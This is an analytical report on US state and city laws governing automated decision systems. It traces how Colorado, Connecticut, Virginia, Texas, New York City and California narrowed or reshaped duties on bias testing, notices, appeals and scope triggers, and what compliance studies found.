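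A person who gets an adverse outcome can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not a score, prediction or opinion. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law required this review where it was technically feasible, so a company that could easily have someone reread a file can now argue that doing so costs too much. The earlier law required only "human review", while the new one requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the primary evidence and not to default to the system's output.

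The comparative fault section covers lawsuits under existing anti-discrimination law, which the act leaves in place. If a rejected applicant wins such a case, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's part in the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. An employer that repurposed a scheduling tool to choose whom to dismiss could not shift liability to the vendor. The act also voids contract terms that require one party to cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination, so a vendor with more bargaining power cannot shift its share to a small customer.

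As before, the law creates no new private right of action, and penalties come from the Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general must now offer 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, except for knowing or repeated violations. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030. From 2028 the office must report each year how many cases it brought and how many cure periods it offered, which should show whether companies treat a first violation as carrying no penalty. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law in its first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

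California's AB 1018, as rewritten that August, covered the same decision areas as this law and had the same deadline for explanations and the same cure period. The bill's drafters very probably worked from Colorado's text.

### What the rewrite removed

Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, by a corporate law firm, calls the new framework "decidedly narrower". The legislature removed:

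- the duty of reasonable care, along with the term "algorithmic discrimination";
- risk-management programmes;
- impact assessments and yearly reviews for discrimination;
- reports to the attorney general when a company discovers discrimination;
- developers' documentation of bias testing, and both parties' public statements about their systems;
- the attorney general's express power to demand assessments and related records;
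- the general duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, part of which returned in a separate chatbot law.

Discrimination remains illegal under other statutes, but SB 26-189 does not require anyone to test for it. Developers must disclose a system's "known" limitations and risks, and a developer that runs no tests will know of fewer. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether developers should have to disclose their test results or state that they did no testing.

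### What widened

Some changes broadened the law's scope. The 2024 law covered only systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output, which is a common definition of AI. Under the replacement law, an automated decision-making technology (ADMT) need only process personal data and compute, so a points formula that a lender wrote by hand could now be covered. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to confirm that tools applying fixed human criteria fall outside the law.

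The original act protected only Colorado residents. The replacement also covers others being evaluated for access to an opportunity in the state, such as someone in Wyoming applying to rent a flat in Denver. Every deployer must keep records for three years.

The exemptions changed in both directions:

| Party or system | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Conditional exemption from risk programmes, assessments and public statements | None |
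| Banks and credit unions | Exempt if their regulators' AI requirements were at least as strict and included regular audits | No general exemption, but federal credit notices can satisfy the notice duties |
| Systems approved by a federal agency | Exempt | Exempt only if they are medical devices under federal oversight |
| Work for the US Departments of Commerce and Defense or NASA | Exempt, except for employment and housing decisions | None |
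| Insurers under Colorado's law on insurance algorithms | Exempt, along with their developers | Insurers and affiliates exempt in their insurance business, but not as employers |
| Hospitals and others under the federal health privacy law | Exempt for some recommendations that a provider had to act on | Largely exempt, except as employers |

A 30-person company will probably have less to do under the 2026 law than under the 2024 one, even though the small-deployer exemption is gone. IAPP points out that the new law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. But the old exemption only excused small firms from duties that the new law drops for everyone, and those firms already had to give people notices and appeals. Their main new duty is record-keeping.

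Banks lost more, because their exemption, when its conditions were met, had covered the entire act. Hospitals gained the most, because most of the law no longer applies to how they treat patients. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and fuller disclosures when they use it to decide who gets financial assistance.

The 2024 law let the attorney general decide whether to make rules. The new law requires him to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations after adverse outcomes and on the rights to correction and human review. It also allows, but does not require, him to make rules on the meaning of "materially influence".

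### The dispute over scope moves to an agency

Attorney General Phil Weiser used that option. On 11 August 2026 his office published draft rules and asked the public to choose between two definitions of a de minimis factor. Employment lawyers at Fisher Phillips warn in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that this choice would decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

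Both versions presume that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision agreed with it and the decision-maker either saw it or saw information it had filtered. The versions differ in what a company can show to rebut that presumption.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor is not de minimis just because other factors counted for more. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output or never looked at the output.

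Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and may be de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role. A company could point to a decision-maker with authority and knowledge of the subject who had reviewed substantial other information that supported the same result.

For example, a recruiter might see that software has scored a candidate 35 out of 100, then read the résumé and reject the candidate. Standard 1 would probably cover the employer unless it had good evidence that the recruiter's judgment was independent of the score. Under Standard 2, the law might not cover the rejection if the recruiter had read the résumé carefully, and the candidate would then have no right under the law to an explanation or a review.

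Standard 2 thus brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature had deleted three months earlier, with a narrower meaning. In 2024 a substantial factor was one that could alter the outcome. In the draft rules, its weight must be comparable to that of the other evidence. Standard 2 also strains the statute's wording, because it treats factors that are more than trivial but less than substantial as de minimis.

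Standard 2 would also bring Colorado closer to California's privacy rules on automated decisions. As IAPP describes them, those rules do not apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Standard 2 treats much the same conditions as evidence that a factor was de minimis. Colorado's statute covers tools that merely "guide" or "assist" a decision, but under Standard 2 many of them could fall outside the statute once a competent person reviews the file.

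Business groups wanted Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, asked for a stronger version of it, and for the rules to recognise that sorting applications for human review does not materially influence a decision. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, which he welcomed, but he still opposed the presumption. He argued that it confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. That is a fair point about any single decision, but the company holds the evidence of how its staff decided, and without a presumption the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

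Elsewhere, the interim draft goes further than the statute's wording. It would require deployers to name data sources, including individual data brokers, and to provide the system's final score when a person asks for their data. If someone else holds the relevant data, the deployer would have 15 days to list every third party that has it. The draft may therefore cover fewer decisions but impose heavier duties for those it covers.

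Consumer groups want stronger rules. EPIC, which commented with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. At the same hearing, technology and banking groups complained that the rules conflict with existing laws and leave too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

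Leaving the definition to an agency makes it easier to change. Narrowing a statute takes majorities in both houses and the governor's signature, but a trade association seeking a narrower rule has to persuade only the attorney general, who must publish a draft, take comments and hold a hearing. The attorney general is also the law's only enforcer. Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so a successor will apply the rules and could amend them through a new rulemaking, although a court could strike down a rule that departs too far from the statute. Comparing versions of the bill would not reveal a concession made through rulemaking, because the text of SB 26-189 would stay the same.

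As of early December 2026, the October interim draft is the latest known version. The mandatory rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and that statement does not bind his successor.

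*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the xAI case was still open and enforcement still suspended on 8 October. So far the suspension has mattered more than the repeal, because SB 26-189 does not replace the 2024 provisions until 1 January and did not postpone their start on 30 June. The court order has therefore been companies' main protection from the old duties in the second half of 2026. From January the duty of care that xAI sued over will be gone, and any challenge to the new law will have to target mostly its requirements for notices, explanations and appeals.

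## The Colorado model in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Colorado was the first state to enact a broad law on high-risk AI systems, but the model came from Connecticut. State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, introduced SB 2 there in early 2024. The bill failed on 8 May, and nine days later Colorado's governor signed a very similar one. Legislators in Virginia and Texas later introduced their own versions.

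None of these three states now has the duties that Maroney first proposed. Connecticut replaced them with notices to workers and job applicants and added several more popular measures. Virginia's legislature trimmed the duties, but the governor vetoed the bill. Texas changed the legal standard so that its law forbids discrimination only when it is intentional.

### How the template spread

In May 2023 Maroney told a reporter that he planned to bring together legislators from different states to work on AI. More than 60 of them began meeting that September, and by October 2024 the group had over 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. AI experts briefed the group at some sessions, and others were open only to lawmakers and their staff. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple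 With AI* (2024) reports that Maroney wrote SB 2 with the group's help.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, organised the meetings of what became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Maroney of Connecticut chaired the steering committee, whose members included Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's law; Michelle Lopes Maldonado of Virginia; and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The sponsors of the main bills in all four states therefore had a regular place to compare drafts.

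Maroney wanted states to share definitions partly because technology companies had complained about a patchwork of state privacy laws. But the members did not all want the same bill. In an open letter published by IAPP, more than 60 legislators promised draft model bills by January 2025, though they said that members who had not written a model did not necessarily endorse it. The letter listed three shared beliefs: that AI policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee important systems. It did not list a duty to prevent discrimination, which proved to be the hardest part of the template to pass.

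FPF withdrew from the group in February 2025 after critics of state AI laws attacked its role. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that FPF was importing European-style regulation. He also said it had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with a conservative group, the Texas Public Policy Foundation. The legislators continued working without FPF, and in May members were preparing a letter against a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). The US Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

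### Connecticut's SB 2 in 2024

Maroney's first AI law passed easily in 2023. It covered only the state's own systems, which agencies and courts must list every year and assess before use. SB 2 applied similar ideas to private companies.

The bill lost some of its enforcement provisions before it reached a vote. One committee version would have let people complain to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities about a company that used a high-risk system. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, called this a back-door private right of action. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) reports that amendments on 17 April removed the complaint provision and made the attorney general the only enforcer.

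The test for which systems the bill covered, however, became broader. CBIA described the amended text as covering systems that made a consequential decision or were a "controlling factor" in one. A week later the Senate passed a text that used the "substantial factor" test, which Colorado soon adopted. A system met that test if it could alter the outcome of the decision.

The text that passed the Connecticut Senate was close to Colorado's law. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) lists the same duty of reasonable care, risk programmes, yearly impact assessments, notices and appeals. Unlike Colorado's law, the bill also covered criminal justice.

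Deployers with fewer than 50 employees had an exemption if they did not train the system on their own data. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) interpreted this as freeing them from all reporting duties and from enforcement. Rice reads it as removing only the requirements for a risk programme and assessments, as Colorado's version did. CBIA also warned that an employer might have to tune purchased hiring software with its own data and would then lose the exemption.

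The Senate passed SB 2 on 24 April by 24 to 12, with every Republican opposed. Among large technology companies, Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Maroney said Google had moved from opposed to neutral, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024).

Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, was the main obstacle. He thought the bill was premature, preferred federal or multistate action, and feared it would hurt the state's technology sector. He told Fortune (2024) that AI start-ups would "be in Georgia or Texas" if the rules were too burdensome. House Speaker Matt Ritter was reluctant to call a vote that would force the governor to veto a bill from his own party. CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) reports that the bill died soon after Lamont told reporters he would veto it.

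Lamont objected to Connecticut acting early and alone, and exempting more companies would not have resolved that objection. Delaying the duties until neighbouring states had similar laws might have. CBIA said businesses and economic development leaders had argued for such a delay, but the bill did not include one.

### SB 2 again in 2025

Maroney used the same bill number in 2025. By then Colorado had become the first state to pass such a law, but Lamont's chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, said that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first few either. CT Mirror (2025) reports that he told legislators the bill's message was "Because we don't understand this yet, you can't innovate here".

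The version that left committee kept the duty of care, the risk programmes and the assessments. It narrowed them in several places, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) sets out:

- A substantial factor now had to alter the outcome. An output did not count if a person had taken part in producing it, had meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result.
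- Algorithmic discrimination meant "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. The committee text of 2024, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had covered anything that materially raised the risk of "unjustified" ones.
- People could appeal only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data.
- Companies had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers.

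A contract option replaced the headcount exemption. A deployer of any size could sign a contract under which the developer took over the risk programme and assessments, as long as the deployer used the system as intended and did not train it only on its own data. This suited a small shop with a willing vendor, but also a national retailer with the bargaining power to demand such a contract.

On the day of the Senate vote in May, Maroney gave up the core of the bill in two steps. In the morning he announced a version that replaced the mandate with an incentive, protecting companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognised risk framework. By the evening he had removed those sections. He told Pluribus News (*Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*) that he had not done the work needed to build a bigger coalition, and that a strong bipartisan vote mattered most.

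The remaining duties required deployers to tell people about high-risk systems, explain adverse decisions and allow corrections and appeals. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* notes that developers no longer had any obligations. However, the definition of a substantial factor returned to the broader wording of 2024, and the bill dropped the cure period along with the old enforcement section. A broad definition burdens companies much less when it triggers only a notice and an appeal, which may be why the 2024 wording could return.

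| Provision | SB 2, Senate text, 2024 | SB 2, committee text, 2025 | SB 2, Senate text, 2025 | SB 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of decision | 9, including criminal justice | 8, without criminal justice | 6, also without health care and insurance | Employment only |
| Substantial factor | Could alter the outcome | Alters the outcome, with an exception for human involvement | Could alter the outcome | Meaningfully alters the outcome |
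| Reasonable care, risk programme and impact assessment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developers' duties | Care and documentation | Care and documentation | None | Information for deployers |
| Cure period | 60 days, until June 2026 | 60 days, guaranteed for curable violations in the first year | None | 60 days, optional, for violations up to the end of 2027 |
| Senate vote | 24 to 12 | No vote on this text | 32 to 4 | 32 to 4 |

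The Senate passed the reduced bill by 32 votes to 4, eight more votes than the year before. But in the House, Ritter again declined to call it for a vote after another veto threat. Lamont told reporters that he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", and he had long argued that existing anti-discrimination laws already applied to AI.

Some of the rights in SB 2 became law that year through a privacy bill, SB 1295. CT Mirror reports that the bill let people opt out of automated systems that use their personal data for significant decisions, question such decisions and, in housing cases, correct inaccurate information before a new decision. Lamont accepted these rights as changes to the state's existing privacy law.

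### SB 5 and the end of the discrimination duty

Lamont, Attorney General William Tong and Maroney wrote the next bill, SB 5, together, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) reports that it passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4. It is now Public Act 26-15. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) dates Lamont's signature to 29 May 2026. His office announced the signing on 2 June without giving its date.

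Private companies now have duties over automated decisions only in employment. From October 2027, an employer must give written notice before it uses software as a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The notice must name the tool and its purpose, list the categories and sources of personal data, and describe how the tool will assess that data. The law does not cover scheduling, productivity monitoring or minor changes to someone's tasks.

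Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter interviews only the top 20. The ranking meaningfully alters who gets a job, so all 200 applicants should receive the notice. Neither the employer nor its vendor has to check whether the ranking disadvantages older applicants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law does not require bias audits or risk assessments.

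A rejected applicant's rights are less clear. Marmor and colleagues say applicants get an explanation and a chance to correct data after an adverse decision, but they seem to have worked from an earlier text, since their account also includes a safe-harbour programme and collective-bargaining rules that the Senate had removed. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), which covers the amended bill, describes the notice given before the decision and mentions no explanation or appeal afterwards.

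Connecticut dropped the term "algorithmic discrimination." Marmor and colleagues note that the term had drawn legal opposition elsewhere, including xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law. That lawsuit can't be the main reason for the change, because Maroney had removed the discrimination sections a year before xAI sued.

SB 5 still addresses discrimination through the state's existing employment law. An employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying that software made the decision. The court or the human rights commission may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results. This gives employers an incentive to test, much as Maroney's abandoned morning draft of 2025 would have, but an employer that expects no complaints can ignore that incentive.

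Only the attorney general, who may offer 60 days to cure violations that occur by 31 December 2027, can enforce the notice rules. Because the notice duties start on 1 October 2027, employers can benefit from this option for at most three months, compared with three years in Colorado.

Much of the rest of the law has little to do with high-risk systems. Operators of AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, must look for signs of suicidal intent and refer users to help. They must also keep their products from forming romantic bonds with minors. Social media platforms must limit minors' personalised feeds to an hour a day unless a parent changes the setting. Employers that announce mass layoffs must say whether AI is a cause, as the Senate's 2025 text also required. The law also creates a pilot programme for independent verification.

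Another section protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. The civil penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, about one minute's revenue for a company at the $500 million annual threshold. The attorney general's power to seek an injunction is probably a stronger deterrent, because a company cannot suspend the injunction while it appeals.

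These additions won no more votes in the Senate, where the count was the same as in 2025, but Governor Lamont changed sides. SB 5 contained two ideas from Lamont's 2025 alternative bill: a statement that discrimination law applies to AI, and a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under lighter rules (SB 5 only orders a plan for one). The law also dropped housing, credit and education. On social media and children, at least, Lamont no longer wanted to leave matters to Congress, saying "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing". Any of these could have changed his position, and their effects are hard to separate because they all came with the same bill.

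### Virginia's HB 2094

Maldonado's bill in Virginia kept the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessment, but applied them to far fewer decisions. AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025) says that a system is a substantial factor only if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision, which the bill defines as using the output without human review or involvement, or without meaningful consideration by a human. The bill would not have covered a decision by a loan officer who considered a credit score and then followed it, though Colorado's 2024 law would have.

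The bill's definitions made it narrower than its list of covered decisions suggests. The list included parole and probation, but the bill did not apply to government bodies, which make those decisions. The list also included access to employment, but the definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context. To be covered, a rejected applicant would have had to argue that applying for a job was not acting in an employment context.

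Andrews, in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, identifies other differences from Colorado's law. The bill left out government services such as Medicaid and required fewer public disclosures. Insurers already under state or federal supervision were exempt, and banks could rely on their own regulators' guidance. The maximum penalty was $1,000, or $10,000 for a wilful violation, compared with $20,000 in Colorado. The attorney general was the only enforcer and could offer 45 days to cure a violation.

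After these concessions, Verizon and the state's broadband association supported the amended bill, but Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it, and EPIC called it "weak". Maldonado told a committee that every stakeholder "got something out of this bill" and also failed to get something into it. The bill passed the Senate 21 to 19 and the House 51 to 47.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the Virginia bill on 24 March 2025. In his veto message he called the framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and said it would burden smaller firms and start-ups most. He added that existing laws dealt with discrimination and privacy. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit sees the veto as in line with the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation. An override needed two thirds of each house, far more than had voted for the bill.

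Youngkin identified a real gap in the bill's treatment of small firms. The bill had special terms for insurers, banks and health-care providers, but the AGORA text has no headcount exemption like the one in Colorado's law. Legislators could easily have added one, but that would not have answered his other two objections, which Lamont had also made in Connecticut.

### Texas and the test of intent

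Capriglione, a Republican, began with a bill much like Colorado's. HB 1709, which he filed in December 2024, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. In March 2025 he introduced a replacement, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

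HB 149 forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and it specifies that disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. It has no high-risk category and no general duty of care. The ban applies to AI systems in general, so it covers more systems than HB 1709, but it forbids a much narrower range of conduct.

The difference matters most for unintended discrimination. A tenant-screening score might, for example, reject disabled applicants twice as often as others because it penalises gaps in employment. Under HB 1709, a vendor that never checked for such a foreseeable problem could have broken the law by failing to take care. Under HB 149, the attorney general would have to show that the vendor or the landlord meant to exclude disabled people. Statistics on who was rejected would not be enough, and a company would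 not break this law by failing to collect them. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149, and he must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. A cure period makes more sense for a late notice or an incomplete assessment than for a ban on intentional discrimination, where it gives a company that meant to discriminate two months to stop. The law also sets up a regulatory sandbox where companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months under relaxed rules.

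The intent test addressed Polis's objection to regulating the results of AI use regardless of intent, which smaller concessions had not addressed. Virginia narrowed when its bill applied, but where it did apply, the duty of care still covered unintended harm. Connecticut avoided the question by dropping the duty, as did Colorado in 2026. Connecticut's Senate had already dropped it in 2025, but that bill still failed because the governor had not agreed to the rest.

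## Workplace rules in New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144 and California's SB 7 and SB 947 covered only the workplace from the start, whereas Connecticut's legislators cut a broad bill down to employment. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, deals with hiring and promotion and made the city the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, deals with discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing SB 7, a broader bill by the same author.

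### An auditor mandate for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results online and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the law gives applicants no right to sue.

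The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can post the figure and keep using the tool. However, DCWP's employer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), notes that other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

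DCWP does not approve auditors. Its guide rules out anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, helped develop the tool, or has a material financial interest in either company. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but only the employer breaks the law if no audit is done. This is awkward because employers usually rent these tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally see the model or its training data.

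### How the city's rules narrowed the scope trigger

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That wording could easily cover a score that a recruiter considers along with a résumé and an interview. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits it to three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
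- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human's judgment.

Suppose an employer bases a hiring decision 45% on a tool's score and 55% on an interview. The score could decide who gets the job, but the rule does not cover the tool. If the employer reversed the weights, the rule would apply to the same software. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* notes that the definition appears to let employers use tools without an audit outside the three situations. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that if a hiring manager in practice pays most attention to the score, it is unclear how anyone outside the company would find out.

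The three-part test was already in DCWP's *Proposed Rule Amendments* of December 2022. Employers and vendors had also asked for other limits. One comment on the first draft, in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), proposed dropping "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the covered techniques. The hospital system NYU Langone Health asked for a health care exemption, saying it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and needed data analytics to process them. The city's guide keeps both techniques and lists no exemption for hospitals.

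Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* explains that the final rules dropped a condition in an earlier draft, which covered only techniques refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. More kinds of software could therefore count as covered tools, but an employer could still avoid the audit by giving the output less weight.

### What researchers and state auditors found

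Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the law's first months. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any errors.

| Employers | Number | Posted audit reports | Posted notices |
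|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The others had not necessarily broken the law, since an employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the rule did not cover how it used one. The researchers call this situation "null compliance," in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

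The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published audits looked surprisingly good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had a reason to withhold an unfavourable audit, because it could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, and the damages could far exceed the city's fines.

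A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many applicants had not given their sex or race, and the researchers showed that tools that appeared to pass the 0.8 test could often fail it, depending on the sex and race of those applicants.

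In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

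Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published bias audits. The department had therefore checked only employers that accepted that the law applied to them, or at least acted as if it did, and did not review any that had decided they were exempt.

DCWP responded that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process to find violations that nobody had complained about, or to research why it received so few complaints. Closer review of published audits may improve their quality, but it won't identify employers that wrongly decided they didn't need an audit.

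### SB 7 and the governor's objections

California's SB 7 covered nearly everything an employer might do with an automated decision system (ADS), from setting schedules to firing people. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* shows that the Assembly made large concessions before passing the bill, removing workers' rights to sue and to appeal, the duties on software vendors and a ban on predicting workers' behaviour. The bill passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9.

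Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. Business groups had complained about more than he did. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, stressed the burden on small and mid-sized firms, and Choi (2025), in *Veto Request*, a state senator's letter to the governor, objected that the bill covered independent contractors. Newsom's message did not ask for a size threshold, and McNerney's next bill did not add one. The three objections that Newsom did raise line up with changes in SB 947 as follows:

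| Newsom's objection | SB 7 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unfocused" notices for even the most innocuous tools | Notice to workers before use, and to job applicants | Notice only after discipline or dismissal based primarily on an ADS |
| Overly broad limits, such as the one on customer ratings | No use of ratings as the only or main input | No such limit |
| The state privacy agency's forthcoming rules should have a trial first | Notices about existing systems due by 1 April 2026 | Duties start on 1 July 2027, with no review of the agency's rules required |

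SB 947 directly met the first two objections, but its only response to the third was to allow more time. Both bills left employers subject to the privacy agency's rules, and neither bill's duties depended on how well those rules worked.

### "Solely" and "primarily"

The signed law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), has two tests. An employer may not rely "solely" on an ADS to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must:

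- have a human corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, peer reviews or the employee's work;
- drop the output if the human cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading;
- tell the employee in writing, at the time of the decision, that it relied primarily on an ADS and that a human reviewed the result;
- describe the employee's own data that the system used, if the employee asks.

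Suppose a warehouse's software gives a packer a low productivity score. If the system dismisses the packer automatically, the employer breaks the law. If a manager dismisses the packer mainly because of the score, the employer must corroborate the decision and give notice. If the manager gives the score less weight than two written warnings, the employer would probably not have to do either. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state bans sole reliance in this way.

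The statute does not define "solely" or "primarily", and employers will first decide whether their use of an ADS meets those terms, much as they do in New York. But California's law helps enforcers challenge that decision. Once they show that an employer used an ADS in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Someone must still bring a case, and an employee who never receives a notice may not know they have reason to complain.

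SB 947's corroboration requirement became easier to meet during 2026. When McNerney introduced the bill, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) promised "independent verification". The June text required an independent investigation by a human reviewer (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). The final law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Such a review may catch a miscalculated score, but it is unlikely to catch one based on faulty sensor readings.

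Other protections shrank between June and August. The June text covered independent contractors and "deactivation" (cutting a gig worker off from an app). The final law covers employees and drops deactivation from its main provisions, though the word remains in the clause on the burden of proof. It gives employees a description of their data instead of a copy.

The June text had also restored the ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour in employment decisions, which the Assembly had cut from SB 7, but the final law dropped it again. A narrower ban remains, covering employers who "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. The earlier wording was "predict or take adverse action". The committee's analysis mentions software that rates workplaces on a "Union Vulnerability Index". Under the final wording, an employer could apparently calculate such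 an index as long as it did not punish anyone as a result.

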